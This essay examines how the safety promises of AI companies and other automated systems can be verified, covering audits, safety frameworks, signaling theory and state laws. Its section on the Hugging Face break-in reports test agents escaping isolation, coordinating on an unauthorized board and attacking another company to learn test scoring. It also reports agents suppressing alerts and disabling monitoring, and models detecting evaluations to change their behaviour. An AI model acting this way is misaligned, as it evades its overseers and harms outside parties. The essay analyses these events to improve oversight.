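### The moral crumple zone

When an automated decision harms someone, the human reviewer may get the blame even if they could not have prevented it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the system and the company behind it. Green applies the idea to human oversight of government algorithms, where that operator is often a frontline official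 who did not choose the tool and cannot change it. If the official takes the blame, the people who could have prevented the harm have less reason to try.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how a company can leave people unprepared to override an automated system. The plane's flight-control software could push its nose down. EDPS explains that Boeing expected the software to handle structured tasks and pilots to manage more difficult situations. But pilots had inadequate training and little information about the software, and they struggled to override it in an emergency. Two planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019. An investigator who asked only why the pilots failed to regain control would have missed Boeing's part in making that difficult.

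The Polish counselors were in a similar but less severe position. The ministry designed the formula and kept it secret until a court intervened, but each counselor formally made the final decision. Anyone who complained about their profile could therefore be told that a person had approved it. Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight can create an illusion of human control when it makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the agency to do so.

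Elish's concept fits Cigna's doctors less well. Executives had designed the process that made a proper review impractical, and the doctors' names were on the denial letters. But the doctors had the training to recognize a bad denial, and they themselves signed tens of thousands of letters a month. It seems fair to hold them partly responsible. The concept is most useful for reviewers who could not have done better, and applying it to everyone who signs what a computer produces would be too generous.

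Sometimes the experts who oversee a system have no power over it. In 2020, Britain's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardize students' grades, and about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual could truthfully say that it had an external advisory group, but EDPS notes that the group could not change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

### New York City's audits of hiring tools

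New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) requires independent bias audits of software that substantially helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. Before using such a tool, an employer must make sure it has been audited within the past year, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates that it will use the tool.

The auditor mainly calculates impact ratios. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75. The auditor does the same for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations of sex with race or ethnicity. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose tool selected women half as often as men would satisfy it by publishing that fact, although the employer might violate other laws against discrimination. The audit also doesn't have to establish whether the tool picks good employees.

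Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers them. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including people's. An employer can therefore avoid the audit by saying that its recruiters review the output and make the real decision.

Few employers have published audits. For *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study by Lucas Wright and colleagues, student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. Gerchick et al. (2025) collected every public audit they could find as of early November 2024, a total of 44 reports covering 116 audits. The companies involved included only about 2% of the Fortune 500.

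These numbers are ambiguous, much as a low override rate is. An employer with no published audit may be breaking the law, may not use such a tool, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool because recruiters have enough say in decisions. Its website doesn't show which is true. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance" because the missing documents did not prove that an employer had violated the law.

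New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is responsible for enforcing Local Law 144, the city's AI hiring law. The New York State Comptroller audited its enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025 and criticized the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the department had found one problem among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 instances of potential noncompliance.

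The Comptroller independently checked the same companies as the department, which is close to the test that would settle the question about Cigna's doctors. Before that check, the department's single finding could have meant that employers were obeying the law. The Comptroller's 17 further findings of potential noncompliance make poor checking by the department the likelier explanation, although some of those cases may turn out to be lawful.

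According to the Comptroller's summary, reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble finding violations when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. Applicants to those employers often didn't know that software had screened them, so they had no reason to complain. The employers who ignored the law most completely were therefore the least likely to get caught, while an employer that published an unflattering audit gave regulators and rejected applicants evidence to use against it.

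The department has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, and DLA Piper advises employers to expect stricter enforcement. The Washington Legal Foundation (August 2026) discussed the Comptroller's findings alongside a different approach in Illinois. Since January 1, 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has required employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and prohibited them from using it in a discriminatory way. An Illinois employer can't satisfy the ban on discrimination by publishing a bad audit result, though someone still has to discover the discrimination.

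## Records of frontier AI companies' safety promises

New York's hiring law at least specifies what employers must publish, whereas frontier AI companies have mostly written their own promises and decided how much evidence to release. In 2023, for example, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models for dangers and protecting them from theft. Apple joined in 2024. Nobody set up a way to check whether the companies kept these promises.

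### Scoring the White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company lets only relevant staff handle its model weights. (Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run it.) Two researchers independently answered every question for all 16 companies, using only what each company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers and settled the rest by discussion.

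"Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?" (2025) scores 16 companies on whether their publicly disclosed behavior fulfills the AI commitments they made to the White House. The average score was 52%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. Companies did worst on securing model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A company earned a point only if the researchers found public evidence, so a zero could mean that it did nothing or that it said nothing. Only one of the eight commitments was to report publicly. Companies also have a good reason not to publish details of their security, which could help thieves. Some companies with a zero hardly develop models, so they may have few weights to protect. The 17% is therefore evidence that the public can't confirm that most of these companies protect their weights, but it doesn't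 measure how many do. Wang and colleagues think companies could safely say more, because for each question about weights, at least one company had published enough to earn the point.

The scores can also be too generous. Half the companies made no models that produce images or sound but still got all four points for watermarking such content, which added 13 percentage points to their totals. All 16 got a point for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to a government consortium, but the researchers couldn't tell whether anyone shared information about risks there.

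### Ratings of safety frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, companies also promised to publish safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI rated the 12 frameworks published by then. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%.

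These scores are low partly because the researchers deliberately chose a demanding standard. But a company that adopted the best competing provision on each criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median, so most companies could have promised much more.

Much of the problem was vague wording. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" to describe major decisions such as pausing development, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. If a company promises to keep risk "acceptable" without saying what that means, nobody can show that it broke the promise.

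Stelling and colleagues rated only the documents. They acknowledge that a careful company with a brief framework would score too low, and that a company that ignored its detailed framework would score too high. This may explain why Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind in their ratings (21% against 20%) but much lower in another group's ratings, which also considered safety research and other conduct. The researchers disclose that SaferAI had helped write the framework that came third, from the Emirati company G42.

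Broader ratings also have limits. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. It ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because OpenAI ran a wider range of tests and worked with varied outside testers. The index came out in July 2026, the same month that OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked another company. OpenAI may well have tested for dangers better than its competitors did, but better testing did not guarantee that it could contain those dangers.

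### What tests of a model can guarantee

In *Security practices in AI development*, Spelda and Stritecky (2025) argue that companies' safety practices made their safety claims acceptable even though the underlying tools could not support those claims. They focus on two tools. In the first, people rank a model's answers, the company trains a second model on the rankings to score new answers, and it then adjusts the original model so that its answers score higher. The second is red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behavior so that the company can train the model against it.

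Neither tool can cover every case. People give inconsistent rankings, and the scoring model may score situations incorrectly when they differ from those it was trained on. Red teaming, like ordinary software testing, misses cases that nobody tries. A program with 40 independent yes-or-no branches has 2⁴⁰ possible paths, more than a trillion, so testers can draw conclusions about the untested paths only by assuming something about where the errors are.

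According to Spelda and Stritecky, companies fill the gap between these tools and a real guarantee by publicly admitting that their methods have shortcomings, announcing research programs to fix them, and publicizing their red teaming. Officials then came to treat this combination as sufficient, for example when a 2023 US executive order relied on red teaming to find dangerous capabilities. Spelda and Stritecky also cite research warning that red teaming can become security theater.

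The technical half of this argument is stronger. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a safety report on a coding model, says that testers spent 1,375 hours looking for "universal jailbreaks", tricks that consistently get past a safeguard, and found six complete ones. The UK's AI Security Institute developed one in about ten hours. OpenAI released the model anyway, citing other layers of protection. This red teaming did not guarantee safety, but it produced findings that reflected badly on the company, which we wouldn't expect if it were only for show.

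Spelda and Stritecky have less evidence that these practices caused the acceptance, because they interpreted documents and did not measure anyone's opinions. Officials may have relied on red teaming because they had nothing better. Red teaming can also reduce risk without guaranteeing safety.

### Four ways a promise can fail

People often accuse AI companies of "breaking their promises", which can mean several things. BetterTogether, the hospital whose doctors check an AI tool's treatment plans, could fail its patients in four ways.

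| Failure | At BetterTogether | What outsiders would need to see |
|---|---|---|
| The promise was false | It says doctors review every plan, but they don't | Records of what the doctors did |
| The hospital changed it openly | It announces that doctors will now review only risky plans | The old and new policies |
| It was too vague to test | It says doctors review plans "where appropriate" | A definition of "appropriate" |
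| The hospital kept it, but it didn't work | Doctors review every plan and catch no mistakes | Error rates before and after review |

False promises are easiest to prove when a company promised to publish something. Stelling and colleagues list six companies, including Mistral, that promised at the Seoul summit to publish frameworks but had not done so. They also report that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card (a document describing a model and its test results), although the company committed in its framework to sharing such results.

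Most other accusations are harder to settle, even when the promise contains a number. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written by Gallagher for the watchdog group the Midas Project, describes several. In August 2025, xAI's framework ruled out deploying a model that lied more than half the time on one test. A week later, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on that test. xAI replied that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

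Google had promised new evaluations whenever an update brought a "material increase in performance". In February 2026, it updated a mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first told the Midas Project that its existing evaluations covered the update, then added that it had run additional evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe. If it did run them, Google may have kept its promise, but users had no evidence of this beyond the company's own statement.

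### OpenAI's reading of its own framework

The Midas Project's best-known charge concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released on February 5, 2026, as the first model it treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. The group claims that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards to stop such a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had not put them in place (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The charge matters legally because California now requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

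OpenAI replied that its framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that also have long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had concluded from tests and the judgment of its internal experts that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, and it was confident that it had complied with the law.

But OpenAI's own safety report gives reasons for doubt. It acknowledges that OpenAI had no robust test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. It also says that US government testers saw the model still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours, but it doesn't say how much people were guiding the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, said the framework's wording did not look ambiguous. The Midas Project said that if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have fixed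 it before the release.

OpenAI's promise was false if the critics have read the framework correctly, and too vague for outsiders to test if OpenAI has. In either case, OpenAI explained what it had meant only after it had a model that seemed to trigger the requirement, and before the release no independent body could rule on whose reading was correct. California's attorney general would not say whether the state was investigating.

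### The break-in at Hugging Face

The safeguards in that dispute were for models that OpenAI uses internally, which can do harm before any public release. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the models escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026), they accessed five customer datasets and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

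METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August 2026. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents (AI systems that act with little human direction) had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI scored the test, whereas Hugging Face's own investigation suggested that they wanted the answers.

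OpenAI did try to isolate the agents, so this looks like a safeguard that failed. But in a lawsuit filed on November 16, California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive and that it knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable". The state wants a court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the alleged violations.

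OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It pointed out that it had published technical and independent reports on the incident and strengthened its safeguards, including through more isolated test environments and additional monitoring. In October, however, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and turn monitoring off.

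The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. No court has tested this claim, and the two figures may not be counts of the same thing. If they are, the public knew about roughly a third of the incidents. Leaving incidents undisclosed makes safeguards look better than they are, whereas in the White House study a company could have good security without disclosing it.

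Critics also asked whether the agents had reached "Critical", the highest danger level in OpenAI's framework, which calls for further safeguards before development can continue. Calvin and the founder of the Midas Project said in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) that the agents appeared to have reached it. As in February, the answer depended mainly on how OpenAI interpreted its own framework.

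### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic openly announced its biggest change to its safety promises. On February 24, 2026, version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. That commitment had implied that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't meet the standard.

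Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic kept its existing protections but turned some stronger future ones, such as security against theft by governments, into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic also promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals, which it does not consider binding.

Anthropic's main stated reason was that the world could become less safe if a careful company paused while less careful competitors continued. Holden Karnofsky, who led the change, gave another reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He wrote that the old policy distorted Anthropic's judgment. If the company declared that a model had crossed certain thresholds, it would have to pause or slow down, so it felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the model had not. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had actually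 made unreasonable decisions. Some of the old policy's requirements also seemed impossible to meet in time without stopping development for years.

For more than two years, Anthropic could get credit for a stricter promise than it had made. The first version of its old promise let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". A footnote in the second version contained a broader exception for cases where a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protections. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving people the impression that it had bound itself.

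*The MisAnthropic Statement*, organized by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, appeared on November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares went on sale to the public. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that the statement had more than 1,000 signatories within a week, and Constantin (2026) notes in *'Not a safe AI company'* that they included Nobel laureates and a leading advocate of faster AI development. The share sale raised more than $81 billion, so Anthropic had a lot to gain from a good reputation, but the statement offers no evidence about how much the company's safety image influenced investors.

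Anthropic dropped the pause publicly, so "quietly" is a poor description. The company announced the new policy, Karnofsky defended it at length, and a public page lists the policy's past versions. The page offers marked-up comparisons for versions 3.1 to 3.3, but not for 3.0, which changed the most. "Quietly" fits the footnote better, and it may also fit a separate, much thinner document that Anthropic published shortly before California's law took effect. Gallagher says Anthropic used this document to comply with the law, which left Anthropic's detailed promises legally unenforceable.

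A change can be announced openly and still be a bad one. Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to view it more favorably, because they think honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. They still worry that competitors will use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the policy no longer requires anything to happen before Anthropic releases a model. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that Anthropic is dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used for marketing. Still, the open announcement gives people who trusted Anthropic because of its promise to pause a chance to reconsider. They would not have had that chance if the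 company had kept the promise on paper and ignored it.

### An outside check on Anthropic's risk report

The Risk Reports are meant to make up for the lost commitment, so their accuracy matters. Anthropic's August 2026 report did more than promote the company. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on it, has a section on a case in which unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources. But in November, METR reviewed Anthropic's report and concluded that it understated how much the company's research was accelerating.

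METR had also examined Anthropic's internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. The understatement in the August report may not have been deliberate, since this kind of acceleration is hard to measure. But that report was meant to inform the public about how serious the risks were, and faster progress leaves less time to prepare for them.

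On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

Version 3.0 set this threshold at AI that can compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. METR's similar-sounding estimate doesn't by itself show that Anthropic had reached the threshold, because METR compared Anthropic's progress with a later period and looked only at well-specified tasks.

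According to Williams and Freund, the threshold matches one in the old policy, and Karnofsky had written that crossing the old threshold would require a pause or slowdown. Version 3.0 only required Anthropic to pursue the relevant goals in its roadmap. If later versions kept these terms, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold once such a declaration no longer threatened its business. This fits Karnofsky's argument that severe consequences discourage honest declarations. It also means Anthropic gave up its promise to pause less than nine months before the promise might have applied.

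Anthropic let METR examine internal data, and METR published a conclusion that contradicted the company. Few of the other promises in this section have been checked this way. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a section on external review, but version 3.0 required a review only when a model was extremely capable and the company had heavily redacted the report. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment of evidence they can't see.

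## Ways to tie acceptance to verified safeguards

When Anthropic let METR examine its internal data, it risked being contradicted, and METR's report did contradict it. A company with more to hide would presumably have been less willing to take that risk. Economists have a theory of when an act like this should change outsiders' minds, which also explains why most announcements should barely change them.

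### When a safeguard is informative

Signaling theory began with a 1973 paper by the economist Michael Spence about job applicants. As *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) explains, an employer who can't observe ability can offer higher wages to people with a certain level of education. Able applicants will get the education and less able ones won't, provided that getting it is so much more burdensome for the less able that the higher wage isn't worth it to them.

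In the same way, a safeguard separates safe developers from unsafe ones when

cost to a safe developer < benefit of being believed < cost to an unsafe developer.

Suppose a safe developer and an unsafe one would each gain $5 million from being believed safe. Announcing that they are safe costs almost nothing, so both do it and outsiders learn nothing. Passing an outside inspection might cost the safe developer $1 million in fees and staff time. The unsafe one might have to spend $20 million on repairs or convincing forgeries, so it would do better not to seek inspection. Expense alone isn't enough to distinguish them, because both would gain from a $3 million advertising campaign about safety.

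*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) applies this reasoning to companies' ethical principles, which may be "completely useless as signals" of what the companies will do. It recommends signals that are hard to send unless they are true, though it notes that this difficulty is a matter of degree.

The theory assumes that developers know whether they are safe. If a hospital's managers hadn't noticed that its doctors' reviews had stopped working, the hospital would volunteer for an inspection and fail it, but the managers would at least learn about the problem.

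A developer benefits from an inspection only by what it adds to a mere announcement. If announcing a safeguard already earns $4.8 million of the $5 million, even a safe developer won't pay $1 million for an inspection to gain the remaining $200,000. The German investors trusted a robo-advisor no more with a mathematical proof than with a certificate, which suggests this situation could be common.

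### How much to believe

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change in belief that a signal justifies. Suppose that half of all developers are safe, and that 95% of the safe ones and 90% of the unsafe ones announce a safeguard. Among 200 developers, 95 safe and 90 unsafe ones would announce it, so the chance that an announcer is safe is

(0.5 × 0.95) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) ≈ 51%.

If 95% of safe developers but only 20% of unsafe ones can pass a check, the chance that a developer who passes is safe is

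(0.5 × 0.95) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.20) ≈ 83%.

| | Safe developers who do it | Unsafe developers who do it | Chance of being safe for those who do | Chance of being safe for those who don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announce a safeguard | 95% | 90% | 51% | 33% |
| Pass a check | 95% | 20% | 83% | 6% |

Passing the check justifies raising the estimated chance that a developer is safe from 50% to 83%, whereas the announcement justifies a change of one percentage point. The chance after a pass depends on the starting estimate. If only one developer in ten were safe, a developer who passed would still have only a 35% chance of being safe. Passing a second check of the same quality would raise the 83% to 96%, but only if the two checks fail for unrelated reasons. Two auditors who rely on the same company documents will tend to make the same mistakes.

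These percentages are invented. In practice, the hard one to find out is the 20%, meaning how often a bad safeguard passes.

### Testing reviewers with planted errors

For human review, an outside team can measure something close to this by planting errors. At BetterTogether, the team could slip 200 wrong treatment plans in among DocBot's real ones. The doctors wouldn't know which plans were fake or when to expect them. If they approved a fake plan, the team would withdraw it before it reached a patient. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags.

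Suppose the doctors catch 30 of the 200, which is a detection rate of 15%. Luck affects the result, so the 95% confidence interval is about

0.15 ± 1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.15 ± 0.05,

or roughly 10% to 20%. If DocBot makes 500 real errors in a year, the doctors will catch about 75 of them, and about 425 will remain (somewhere between 400 and 450).

The hospital usually won't know how many errors DocBot made, but it can estimate the total from the ones its doctors corrected. If doctors catch 15% of errors and corrected 75 real ones, DocBot probably made about 500. The estimate is rough, because a detection rate anywhere from 10% to 20% would imply a total between 375 and 750.

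All of this assumes that planted errors resemble real ones. The results will overstate how well doctors catch errors if the team plants doses a hundred times too high, and understate it if the team plants only the subtlest mistakes. The best errors to plant are probably real ones that were discovered later, at this hospital or elsewhere. Even these are likely to overstate the doctors' performance somewhat, since they exclude errors that nobody noticed.

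The test also needs plans that experts have confirmed as correct, to measure how often doctors introduce errors into them. DocBot produces nine right plans for every wrong one. If doctors catch 15% of the wrong plans but introduce errors into more than about one in 60 of the right ones, they add more errors than they remove.

An outsider should choose the errors, because the hospital could pick easy ones. The result would be a number that patients can understand. This hospital could truthfully say both that its doctors review every plan and that they catch 15% of wrong plans, but the second statement is much less reassuring.

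### Audits at four levels of assurance

Planted errors are a suitable test for work with many similar cases. But a frontier AI company also promises to prevent rare events, such as the theft of a model, and outsiders can judge those promises only by examining its systems, records and staff. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how far readers can rely on such an audit.

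| Level | What auditors do | What they can detect | What remains unknown | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Spend a few weeks testing one system from outside and reading selected documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Whether staff follow the documents; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
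| AAL-2, moderate | Spend months repeating some of the company's tests, interviewing staff and reading internal records | Negligence; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in other areas; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Monitor the company for years with full access to its models and decisions | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
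| AAL-4, very high | Add several independent teams, unannounced inspections and checks of the hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new ways to evade checks; unknown flaws in cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-1 was achievable immediately and AAL-2 by mid-2026. They expected AAL-3 in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 at best. They recommend AAL-1 for every frontier developer and AAL-2 soon for the leading ones. They call their cost estimates very uncertain, and some of the paper's many co-authors work for organizations that evaluate or insure AI systems and might profit from audits.

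The most important difference is between finding mistakes and finding fraud. At the lower two levels, auditors mostly assume that the company isn't trying to deceive them. Such an audit would probably expose a hospital whose managers wrongly believed their reviews still worked, because they would hand over the records, but it might well pass one whose managers knew the reviews were worthless and had prepared for the auditors. The share of unsafe developers who pass therefore depends partly on how many of them are dishonest.

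The price of an audit can't be much of an obstacle for the leading AI companies. They are more plausibly deterred by what auditors might find, and signaling theory requires a good check to deter companies with weak safeguards more than those with strong ones. For the same reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assume the worst when a company refuses access without good justification, as financial auditors already do.

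An audit also goes out of date when the company changes the model, which may happen within days or weeks. The paper recommends certificates that name the model version and safety settings they cover, and that lapse automatically when either changes in a way that matters.

### Safety cases

Auditors need to know exactly what a company claims. A company can set this out in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included them in their safety frameworks.

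BetterTogether's main claim would be that medical review reduces harm from DocBot. It would have to support this with smaller claims, such as that doctors have time to read each plan, notice most of the dangerous mistakes and seldom spoil a good plan. Duty rosters could support the first claim, and tests with planted errors could support the other two. A critic could then challenge a specific claim. For example, a 15% detection rate would disprove the claim that doctors notice most dangerous mistakes, even if the rosters showed that they had enough time.

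Writing a safety case does not by itself verify that a system is safe. Its writers usually want to persuade, and they may overlook hazards. Engineers use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that merely rubber-stamp a decision. Feakins and colleagues think frontier AI companies risk this because their safety cases focus on release and argue, in effect, that a model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Airliners are safe because of engineering decisions throughout their development, and test flights are only one step. The researchers want the safety case to start before training and continue until the company retires the model.

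This criticism seems right about what a good safety case should contain, but it may require more than anyone can yet supply. Aircraft engineers can explain why a wing will hold, but AI developers often can't explain why a model behaves as it does, so they have to rely more on testing. If developers said this openly in a safety case, it would still help auditors, who could see how much depended on the tests.

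### Proving that the tested model is the deployed one

Even a perfect test provides little assurance if the company then gives users a different model. Technical attestation addresses this with a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed-off part of a computer chip whose contents even the machine's owner can't read or alter.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and Marino, 2025) describes how such an audit could work. The company loads its model into the sealed environment and the auditor loads the test, and neither has to show the other what it loaded. The chip then signs a statement that this exact model, identified by a digital fingerprint, got this score on this exact test. The statement goes into a public registry. When someone later uses the model, their software can check that its fingerprint matches the one in the registry.

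Customers can't yet do this with most commercial models. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that neither Google's Vertex AI nor Amazon's Bedrock, two large services for running models, offers such attestation through its customer interface. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that attestation on AI chips needs more research before regulators could rely on it, though Nvidia's H100 chip has a relevant feature. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried secure evaluations on H100s, but only with small systems that weren't in commercial use, according to Brundage and colleagues. For now, AAL-2 auditors can compare statistical patterns in the outputs of the tested and deployed models, but this is weaker evidence.

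Attestation also can't show that the test was any good. *AI Identity* (2026) notes that a trusted execution environment will faithfully run whatever code it receives, whether or not its purpose is legitimate. Volkswagen's diesel cars ran the same software in the laboratory as on the road, but that software detected the test and reduced emissions only then. A matching fingerprint would not have revealed the cheating. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) warn in *Closing the AI Trust Gap* that the most capable AI models also increasingly detect when someone is testing them and adjust their behavior.

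### What the law requires

Companies can decline any of these checks unless a law requires it. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. It was due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed it by 16 months for some systems and two years for others. California, New York and Illinois have laws on frontier AI developers.

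| Law | When it applies | Does it require publication? | Does it require an independent check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | December 2027 or August 2028 | No | Not in Article 14; elsewhere the Act requires one for some systems |
| California, SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Yes, a safety framework | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | From January 1, 2027 | Yes, a safety framework | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | From the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 | Yes, a safety framework | Yes, every year |

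Article 14 comes closest to requiring a safeguard that works, since it demands *effective* oversight. But for most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, the provider assesses its own compliance. Outside bodies assess some biometric systems and some products that already needed outside approval. They would mainly examine whether a system's design allows good oversight, which doesn't show how carefully doctors at a particular hospital use the system.

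The California and New York laws mainly make companies publish and report. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) explains that California gives developers 15 days to report a safety incident, while New York will give developers with over $500 million in revenue 72 hours. Publishing has some value even if nobody checks the claims, because a false statement can then bring a penalty. But New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, or at most 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue. If a company expects a one-in-ten chance of being caught, that fine adds only $100,000 to the expected cost of a false promise.

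Illinois modeled its law on the bills in those two states (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). The governor signed it on July 6, 2026. The law goes further than those bills by requiring independent third parties to audit companies' safety practices every year. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) identifies it as the first state law to do so, and *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026) calls this a new standard.

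How informative these audits are will depend on their criteria, because a company can follow a framework that doesn't reduce risk. New York City's hiring law already requires independent audits, but few employers have published one.

### Auditors who depend on the companies they audit

A company that picks and pays its auditor can hire a different one after a bad report. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a familiar problem from other kinds of audit. Brundage and colleagues note that a fixed fee doesn't solve it, since the auditor may still want next year's contract. Other professions limit how much of a firm's income can come from one client, often to 10% or 15%. Such a limit is harder to apply when there are only a handful of frontier AI companies.

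A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides direct evidence that the design of an audit can change both what auditors report and how the audited companies behave. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) studied factories that normally hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. The reform combined several changes, so we can't tell how much the payment mattered, and factory emissions are easier to measure than the safety of an AI model.

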